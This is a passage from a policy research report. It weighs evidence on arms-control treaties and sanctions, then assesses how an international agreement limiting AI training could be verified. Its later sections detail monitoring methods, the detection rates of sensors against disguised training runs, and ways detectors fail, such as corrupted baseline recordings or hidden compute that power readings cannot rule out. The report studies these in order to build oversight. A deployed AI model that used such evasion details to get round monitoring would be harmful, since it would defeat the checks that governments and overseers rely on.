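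CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but matching cannot remove differences that researchers cannot measure, such as a leader's secret wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, so it is fairly safe to say that the treaty helped. A smaller hidden factor could still mean that it helped much less than sixfold. Reclassifying a handful of cases can also change a study's findings, because few countries have built nuclear weapons and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended.

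According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu think the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty works partly through domestic politics and partly by giving states information about each other, which gives them more to lose by cheating. But their estimate of its effect covers everything that came with membership, including inspections, access to reactor technology and pressure from the superpowers. A new treaty with similar wording but no superpower backing might achieve much less.

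A regime's past performance may also affect compliance. To explain why compliance varies even while a treaty's rules stay the same, Kaplow (2014) proposes that states look at a regime's record when they decide whether to keep their own promises, at least where each state's restraint depends on that of others. Data on violations of the nuclear rules strongly supported this. If Kaplow is right, an unpunished violation can damage a regime even if no other state leaves, as none did after North Korea withdrew. But violations may cluster for some other reason, such as a tense decade that tempts several states at once.

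### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Selection can also hide the success of sanctions. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, and 15 of them depend on American trade and protection. A credible threat of sanctions deters those 15. The other five go ahead and continue even after the United States imposes sanctions on them. The sanctions failed in every case where they were imposed, but the threat of them stopped three-quarters of the possible programmes.

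The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this is roughly what happened. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the American threat credible. Using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a list of American sanctions, Miller found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to start weapons programmes after those laws passed. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way, because by then only isolated regimes were willing to start one. A Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since.

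Threats sometimes ended an existing programme. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), concludes from case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan that this can happen if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Julia MacDonald found the argument about sanctions convincing in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, where other scholars discussed Miller's later book.

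Miller's explanation is hard to separate from others because, in the same years, many more states joined the NPT and the nuclear suppliers began coordinating their exports. The states that feared American sanctions were often the ones that joined, so part of the fall in new programmes could appear in both Miller's estimate and Fuhrmann and Lupu's. Miller's comparison between states that depended on the United States and states that did not helps, because a change that affected every country equally would not produce a difference between them. For other technologies, the main lesson is that a threat of sanctions has to be in place before a government begins a programme, and will have little effect on a state that does not depend on the country making it.

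### Technical aid and weapons programmes

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested whether helping NPT members with peaceful nuclear technology undermines the treaty. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), they found that states receiving IAEA aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The skills states gain from such aid are close to those a weapons programme needs.

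Selection could also produce this result. A government considering a bomb has more reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle than with cancer treatment, and it might have pursued the bomb without the aid.

Others doubt that civil programmes lead to weapons so readily. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation can seriously hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. His main case is Yugoslavia under Tito, where contacts abroad gave scientists alternatives to working on a bomb. The case shows that foreign help doesn't automatically add to a weapons programme, though we can't tell from one country how often it has the opposite effect.

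*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, also by Miller, accepts that a civil programme increases technical capacity but argues that it also creates obstacles to building weapons. The programme draws foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and its reactors need imported fuel and parts, which gives the country more to lose from sanctions. These obstacles exist largely because governments worried about proliferation created them, so the prediction that nuclear power would spread the bomb may have helped prevent that spread.

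These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Brown and Kaplow's result concerns aid with the most sensitive technology, while Miller's concerns nuclear power in general. A regime could therefore offer its members reactors, medical isotopes and fuel but withhold the means of making fuel. Withholding those means would also preserve the regime's leverage over its members.

### Treaties in other fields

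There is much more evidence from outside arms control, though it is less directly relevant. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a 2022 review they published with colleagues, which collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Most of the others, including security treaties, had no measurable effect.

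York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) reports that in the fields where treaties performed badly, the only design choice linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness. Hoffman adds that successful treaties seemed to work by spreading norms. Studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of a treaty's entry into force found none.

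The team had announced in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare treaties by field and by type of enforcement, so the enforcement result is less likely to be a pattern the researchers only noticed afterwards. But selection bias comes from the clauses governments accept as well as the treaties they join, since governments accept penalties more readily when they already expect to comply.

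The review pooled Z-statistics, which divide each estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A tiny effect in a huge sample can have the same Z-statistic as a large effect in a small one. The review is therefore better at showing whether treaties had an effect than how big it was. Its finding of "no measurable effect" for security treaties does not rule out that one of them, such as the NPT, had an important effect.

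Many oversight clauses in human rights and environmental treaties only require governments to send reports to a committee, which is very different from having inspectors take samples in a chemical plant. The result on transparency is therefore limited evidence against monitoring, and penalties also require someone to find the violation first. The result does count against a regime that collects information without a plan for using it. Research from York University suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for breaking them.

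Agreements among friendly states may do better. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* examines pacts between pairs of states on matters such as joint exercises, arms sales and sharing secrets. Pairs that had many partners in common cooperated more under these pacts, which the article attributes to their policies growing more alike. This is encouraging for coalitions of like-minded states, but the pacts cover things both governments want to do, so the finding doesn't show whether friendly states would give up a valuable technology for each other's sake.

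### Which technologies states agree to limit

The studies so far compare states or treaties, while *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares technologies. It lists 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in modern times, from firearms to cyber weapons. It counts some of them more than once because they changed so much, which gives 29 episodes.

The study coded each episode on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether military and civilian versions of the technology look different, are made differently and are deployed differently, and on how quickly someone could convert one to the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and is cheap to adopt.

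Both scales bear on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and whatever they see reveals more about other things when integration is high. Together the two scales produce four zones, and the last column below counts the episodes in which states reached some agreement.

| Zone | Distinguishable? | Widely integrated? | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
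| Permissive | Yes | No | Long-range rockets from 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes | Warships, aircraft | 16 of 16 |
| Detection constraint | No | No | Nuclear, chemical | 3 of 6 |
| Dead zone | No | Yes | Cyber, biological since 1953 | 1 of 5 |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is isolated from most other military and industrial activity, so an inspector in a reactor hall learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials who worried in 1967 about Soviet spying through the IAEA mentioned only nuclear secrets. Chemical weapons likewise had a narrow military role, and states accepted intrusive inspections of them too.

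Cyber weapons are in the dead zone, where inspectors would need to see a great deal and almost anything they saw could be sensitive. States have considered limits on these weapons but agreed on none. Vaynman and Volpe also place biological technology in the dead zone from 1953 onward, when the molecular biology revolution began to spread it through the economy. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement covering a technology in the zone, and it has no inspectors.

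In the disclosure zone, states can often manage without inspections because their own intelligence services can recognise weapons such as battleships. When states need inspections, they limit where and when inspectors can go. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe included such limits, and the 1987 missile treaty ended inspections after a fixed period.

Space weapons became harder to ban as satellites gained more uses. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from military ones, so the 1967 Outer Space Treaty could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle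 on the list of banned weapons, and Washington could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. The United States and the Soviet Union signed missile agreements in 1979 and 1987, so hostility between them cannot fully explain why the space talks failed.

The rocket case is less clear. Coe and Vaynman credited satellites with making the missile limits of the 1970s possible, but Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets. Military missiles moved into hardened silos, while civilian launchers grew larger and continued to use open pads at well-known sites. Satellites and the changes in rockets probably both mattered, since states could use silos to identify military missiles only if they could photograph them.

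Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. But they coded the episodes themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended. Chemical technology and biological technology since 1953 have the same codes: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they place chemical technology in the detection zone, where inspections should be possible under the theory, and biological technology in the dead zone.

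There are so few cases that reclassifying one technology can change the results. The evidence on distinguishability is strong. There were agreements in all 18 episodes involving distinguishable technologies, although victors imposed three of them on defeated countries, and in only 4 of the 11 other episodes. The evidence on integration is weaker. Among technologies that are hard to distinguish, states reached agreements on 3 of 6 niche ones and 1 of 5 widely integrated ones. If chemical technology were counted as widely integrated, the figures would be nearly the same for both groups, at 2 of 5 and 2 of 6. If biological technology were counted as niche, they would be 4 of 7 and 0 of 4. The negotiating records on space support the role of integration better than these counts do.

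The data also show only whether states reached an agreement, not whether they kept it. The biological treaty, which the Soviet Union broke, and the naval treaties, which Japan broke, both count as agreements.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside and a government that opened its algorithms to inspectors could expose many other weapons and products. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of which systems they have, though other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

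Their data do not settle the matter for AI chips because they left out anything that is only a component of a weapon, such as microprocessors. They say most of the excluded technologies would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. But they note that states had little to gain from limiting such components, which may be why nobody tried. That reason would no longer hold if governments came to see large collections of AI chips as dangerous in themselves.

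### Games with an uncertain threshold

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem. In a public-goods game, each player can keep money or contribute some of it to benefit the whole group. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used such a game to study disasters that strike when a group contributes too little.

*Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) reports an experiment in which students played in groups of ten. Each student had ten chips that cost 10 cents to contribute and ten that cost €1, and every chip contributed paid each player in the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players could make non-binding proposals and pledges.

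If everyone contributes 15 chips, each pays €6. A player who contributes nothing saves the €6 but leaves the total at 135, short of the target, which costs that player €15. Nobody gains by holding back as long as the others contribute. Most groups reached the target, and the results changed little when players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. An extra €1 chip then reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it. With the 5-cent return, that player gets back 20 cents. The ten players together get back €2, so the group would still gain from contributing more, but each member does better by leaving it to the others. Cooperation collapsed and disaster became almost certain.

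Barrett and Dannenberg then tested how much uncertainty it takes to undermine cooperation in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With the payoffs above, their theory predicts a sharp dividing line when the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide. If the range is narrower, one more €1 chip is worth its cost to the player who contributes it. The players' behaviour did change markedly around that line, so a modest improvement in knowledge could rescue cooperation if it narrowed the range enough to cross the line, but achieve little otherwise.

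Later experiments agree that uncertainty about the threshold reduces cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. Players who knew the threshold contributed close to what they had pledged, while those who didn't know it pledged less than they proposed and contributed less than they pledged. Cooperation was especially low when players also didn't know how likely each threshold was. Groups coped better if members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly.

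Barrett and Dannenberg also studied the kind of game that trade penalties create. In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2017), groups could choose between two games. One was an ordinary public-goods game, in which full cooperation gave the best payoff but each player was always tempted to hold back. The other had a tipping point, like the ten-state example with its penalty on leavers, so players gained by contributing once enough others did. Its best possible payoff was lower, much as a trade penalty also costs the members who impose it. Groups did significantly better with the tipping point, yet many repeatedly chose the ordinary game, apparently attracted by a higher payoff that they then failed to reach.

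### From students to governments

The share of student groups that avoid disaster in these games is no guide to the share of treaties that will succeed. A student risks a few euros for about an hour and has nobody else to satisfy. A government may believe that its survival is at stake, and it has to satisfy its armed forces, companies and voters. It also deals with the same rivals for decades, which gives it ways to reward and punish them that the students lacked.

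The experiments are more useful for testing how a rule changes incentives. If cooperation collapses among ten people with identical payoffs who can see what everyone contributed, there is little reason to expect rival governments to do better with worse information. Success in the laboratory is weaker evidence of how governments would behave, because the conditions were so favourable. The games also provide little evidence about inspections, since the players could not hide what they did.

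In the threshold games, one player's extra chips can make up for another's missing ones. Greenhouse gas emissions work in a similar way, as does the combined risk of accidents at many laboratories. The results are harder to apply to weapons, because if a single state could cause the disaster with one secret weapon, extra restraint by the others would not make up for it.

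## Technical studies of monitoring AI development

Unlike the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, who could see what everyone had contributed, governments that agreed to limit AI development would have to build a way to see whether others were complying. Most monitoring proposals start with the chips, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of them, in large buildings that draw a lot of electricity.

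A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a very large body of data. The developer then serves the model by running copies of the finished weights to answer users. The same chips can usually do both, so inspectors enforcing a limit on training would need to know where the large stocks of chips are and whether those chips are training a model or serving one. The inspectors would also need to know how much computation each training run used, and whether the model that passed the safety tests is the one people are using.

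A limit on computing can apply to the total number of operations or to the number per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that an agreement must also specify which types of chip count towards the limit. The survey covers only chips specialised for AI and leaves open whether large numbers of consumer graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement.

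### One declared training run

Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a company declares that it will train a model on 20,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second but achieves about 40 per cent of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The run would take about 4 × 10^25 operations, well under the limit. At full speed, the same chips would slightly exceed the limit in the same time. Counting chips and days is therefore not enough to show that the company complied.

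*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that AI rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reporting does not replace outside oversight.

Inspectors would start by visiting a data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart judge that these visits need no new technology and could begin as soon as governments agreed to them.

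A server could also verify roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on it.

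Neither method finds undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and several small sites can increasingly work together as one.

The company would also keep records of the run, including copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. It would give inspectors a hash of each record, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. The hash reveals practically nothing about the record's contents, but inspectors can use it later to check whether the company has rewritten the record.

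Other designs collect evidence without relying on the company. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to copy the data passing between machines. Inspectors would then examine random samples of the data on computers cut off from every network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre. The device would make it harder to take the results of undeclared work out of the building but would not directly prevent the work.

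Inspectors could then recompute randomly chosen intervals of the run, starting from the weights saved at the beginning of each interval and checking that they arrive at the weights saved at the end. The IAEA's sampling formula gives a rough estimate of the work involved. Suppose that 2 per cent of the records are false. If the company saved its weights 1,000 times, inspectors would have to recompute 109 intervals for a 90 per cent chance of checking at least one false record, which would occupy about 2,200 chips for 60 days. If it saved them 10,000 times, they would have to recompute 115 much shorter intervals, which would occupy about 230 chips for 60 days. Saving more often reduces the computation needed for verification but requires more storage.

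The formula again assumes that inspectors will recognise any false record they check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists how to detect records designed to pass such a check as an unsolved research problem. Recomputation would also need a computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak the company's weights and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggests that cryptography could let the two sides check each other without revealing their secrets, but Ansari reports that zero-knowledge proofs, one such method, are too inefficient for training runs of this size.

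Even perfect recomputation would show only that the declared work was real. The company must also account for so much of its chips' time that too little remains for a violation. Independent sensors are meant to help with this.

### What the sensors have detected so far

Most of the methods above exist only as designs, or have worked only between parties that trust each other. In 2026, however, several groups tested sensors and published error rates. Two of them built classifiers to distinguish AI training from other computing work. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier used measurements of the electric current flowing into a chip and was right 97 per cent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari's used readings from the chips themselves and was right 98 per cent of the time across nine types of chip. Both did much worse against some kinds of disguised training that were absent from their training data, with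 detection falling to 43 per cent in the worst case. Gargiulo and Kulp added a second check, which brought their detection rate back to at least 98 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that learned what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

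These are very good results for one chip running a small model. But at the same rate, 20,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms that came from only a few chips, since a large training run needs thousands working together. Nobody has yet shown how well this works in a real data centre.

The detector also depends on a complete and accurate recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recording, the detector raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would have known that something was wrong. A corrupted recording was more dangerous, because the detector could miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Testing the detector on work known to be training exposed only some of the failures, so inspectors would have to supervise the original recording closely. These results fit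 Scher and Thiergart's prediction that identifying work from power use would be difficult against a determined state, but might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

A power meter on the whole building would be easier to install than thousands of probes. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method of detecting this pattern in power use even when its timing drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

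That rate would mean nearly three false alarms a day at every site. Watching for a full day worked better. Against the most successful of eight disguises, the method caught at least 87 per cent of runs, with false alarms in 0.1 per cent of cases. In small-scale training, that disguise also forced the developer to use 93 to 267 per cent more computation to get an equally good model, a burden even if the run goes undetected. All the power readings were simulated, though, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, there were no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, so these studies provide figures that were missing.

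Detecting training is easier than measuring how much computation it uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, calculates an upper limit on the computation that could be hidden from power readings, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. For Nvidia's A100 chips, the limit was 1.16 in the worst case, so the readings ruled out nothing. One deliberately disguised workload hid at least 0.41 of declared capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 if inspectors could also rerun the declared work and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions.

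At full capacity, the 20,000-chip data centre could perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If those fractions held there, a gap of 0.41 would leave room for 2.6 × 10^26 hidden operations, more than twice a limit of 10^26. A gap of 0.059 would leave room for about 3.7 × 10^25, too few to break that limit but more than enough to break one of 10^25. Power meters therefore need recomputation to back them up, and the accuracy required of the two together depends on the limit governments set.

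### Matching the tested model to the one in use

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a firm that builds verification hardware, says one claim a regime might check is that the model a data centre is serving has passed particular tests. The simplest check is to compare a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights in use. Inspectors must also know that the chips are really running those weights. Some AI chips have a protected area that runs only approved code and can issue a signed statement of what it ran. Ansari notes that the version on Nvidia's H100 could not yet cover work spread over many chips, and that its designers had not intended it to withstand a government that physically held the chip.

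Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more optimistic. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes that properly designed systems can already keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that cryptography can prove this to outsiders without revealing the model's weights. The principle is sound, but inspectors checking a state that owns the machines face a stronger opponent than a company protecting itself from hackers does.

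Even with proof that the right model was tested, the test itself may be inadequate. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, examined how much computation AI agents needed to solve software and hacking tasks. Longer tasks needed more, so a test with a fixed limit on computation can understate what a model can do. An agreement would have to specify both the tests and how much computation the model may use during them.

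### How the main assessments differ

Broader assessments have considered whether these pieces could form a working regime. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use external devices (network taps and physical sensors), and three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The researchers argue that each layer could in principle verify compliance alone. If each had an even chance of missing a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But the layers could fail together, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. Baker and colleagues also rate the effectiveness of all three human layers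 as unclear.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that treaties might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. They still concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, though not today. Their plan combines simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres with a jointly checked centre for analysing sensitive evidence. They expected only limited verification of AI in weapons and other mobile devices, even after five years.

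*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest assessment, is a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. In the example of the training run, inspections would fit most naturally under oversight, recomputed samples under proof, and chip monitoring under infrastructure. The paper also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, since even an American device that works well is of little use if China suspects that it contains a hidden listening function.

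| Assessment | Main assumptions | Usable now | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Strong political will; well-resourced states may cheat | Inspections, cameras, interviews | Under 2 years for one add-on device; years for most other tools |
| Harack and colleagues | Training spreads easily; algorithms improve fast; secret uses included | Agreements to pool resources | About 5 years for rules on data centres |
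| Baker and colleagues | Violations take thousands of chips for months | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Major research progress on the technical layers |
| Ansari | Attackers range from companies to states; chipmaking stays concentrated for now | Inspections, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to deploy |
| Shih and colleagues | The United States and China share some safety commitments | Varies by method | More research, testing and talks with authorities and industry |

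The longest estimate is five and a half to eight years. If work had started in December 2026, the new chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Much of the difference from the other estimates comes from what each group wants to build. Ansari's figures are for features inside new chips, which manufacturers would have to design and sell in large enough numbers to replace the old ones. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years is for designing and testing a secure device that technicians could attach to existing chips. An agreement that governments needed soon would therefore have to start with inspectors and external devices.

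The assessments disagree more directly about limiting connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart see promise in giving small groups of chips enough outside bandwidth to send text to users but too little to train a large model together. Ansari rates such limits as speculative if built into the chip, and cites research in which training needed a hundred times less bandwidth than before. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the most advanced ones, so bandwidth limits might still slow a violator, but negotiators would be unwise to base a long-lasting treaty on them.

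Baker and colleagues also raise a problem that better technology won't solve. Inspectors might prove that a run stayed under a set number of operations, or that a model scored below a set level on a test, without anyone knowing whether those limits prevent the harm that worried governments.

### Chips compared with uranium

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate states. The easiest to copy was its database of public information, which automatically gathers news reports, scientific papers and company announcements for analysts to check. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission, though it would contain only published information.

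Krawec rated voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, because it depends on companies' goodwill. Some companies already do it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing power, and announces a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. Krawec rated the AI equivalent of a nuclear inventory, a list of all the hardware in a data centre, as hardly feasible, because no international body has the authority to demand the list. Listing the hardware is easier than getting that authority, which is why Scher and Thiergart can still call inspections ready.

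Chips resemble nuclear material in some ways that help monitoring. Inspectors can count them, and manufacturers can give each one a unique identity. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants made more advanced chips, and that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the most advanced production. Inspectors could use a registry to track each chip from the factory to its destruction, much as inspectors in Iran tracked centrifuge parts from the workshop. Like a supplier group, a registry works only while production stays concentrated.

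The IAEA's seals also suggest a realistic standard of security. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware does not have to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves evidence that inspectors can find. A state might manage to alter a few chips undetected, but doing the same to thousands would be very expensive. The more serious danger is a flaw introduced during design or manufacture, which could affect every chip. The country that makes the chips would have the best opportunity to introduce one, so other countries have reason to want their own experts to examine the design.

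The comparison with nuclear accounting does not extend to the models that chips produce. Nuclear accounting works because material that leaves a plant is missing from its stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a single portable drive. Monitoring chips can help show that a developer trained a dangerous model, but once a copy has left the building, inspectors would have to find the chips that run it, and there may be far fewer of these than were used to train it.

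A chip also keeps no lasting trace of its past work comparable to the particles that inspectors swab from surfaces in an enrichment plant. Inspectors who arrive after a secret run has ended would depend on records, sensors and witnesses. Continuous monitoring therefore matters more for AI than for stored uranium, which inspectors can always measure again.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an earlier study by Mauricio Baker, concluded that with the right preparations, the foreseeable problems of AI verification would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. The preparations included affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an incomplete early system that governments could expand quickly in a crisis. The sensor tests of 2026 are a start on checking chips. For the early system, governments would need to give inspectors some legal authority before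 agreeing on strict limits.

### A fixed limit on computation

The amount of computation needed for a given AI ability falls whenever someone finds a better training method, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and the designers' skill, and changes slowly. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a fixed limit of 10^26 would no longer stop anyone from training it.

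On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit in the example would have let all of those models through. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude needed, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. If outside specialists overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs, governments should not expect to measure a rival's runs accurately from a distance.

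backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figures bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because chips outside the monitored centres might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covered most of the year's models and not necessarily the most powerful ones, which may have used more. Nesov is right about the wording, so the figures don't show that anyone can train the very best model with fewer than 10^26 operations. They do show that a limit of 10^26 misses models close to the best.

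Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported a California AI safety law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, the figure the EU already uses to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. Ansari cites other experts who had recommended that the EU raise its figure to 10^26, because the computation used for the largest models has been growing quickly. The two recommendations serve different purposes. A threshold must rise as models grow if it is meant to cover only the few largest. Catching a particular dangerous ability requires lowering the threshold over time, because more efficient training lets developers reach that ability with less computation.

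Lowering the threshold also makes verification harder. At the speeds in the example, 20,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days, while 10^25 operations would need only 2,000 chips over the same period, so inspectors would have to account for data centres a tenth of the size. That is near the lower end of the range Baker and colleagues designed their system to cover, and another tenfold cut would fall below it. Training thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a model after training, which can greatly increase what the model can do.

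A regime could instead limit a model's measured abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, in which developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write code and solve scientific problems. Limits on ability would stay meaningful as algorithms improve, but inspectors would need access to the models, which companies and governments guard more closely than the number of chips they own.

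## Proposed AI regimes and what governments, developers and the public have said

Inspectors could probably check some limits on AI within a few years, but only if governments agreed to let them. Proposals for such an agreement differ over who should join and how much each member should give up. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries that regulate AI properly and restricting trade with the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China.

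Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare keeping advanced AI within a small club of powers, placing verified limits on everyone, and giving an international body a monopoly. The halt is an example of verified limits. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, look for a way to prevent superintelligence without relying on the superpowers to act first.

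| Proposal | Who joins | What it restricts | Who checks | What members gain | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Any country that meets the standards | Large civilian training runs, AI companies, data centres | An international body audits governments, which check companies | Open trade in AI and chips | They lose members' markets and chips |
| Halt | The United States and China, then everyone | Large training runs and some research | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Assurance that rivals have stopped | Export controls, sanctions, possibly sabotage or force |
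| Non-proliferation | A few leading powers and states that renounce the technology | Its spread beyond the club | Mostly export officials | Leaders keep their position, others get AI services | They cannot buy the inputs |
| International monopoly | Ideally all states | Advanced AI outside one shared body | The body, through its control of chips | A share of what it produces | They cannot train advanced models |
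| Middle-power coalition | States other than the superpowers | Development of superintelligence | The members | More bargaining power | Joint trade restrictions |

### Certifying countries

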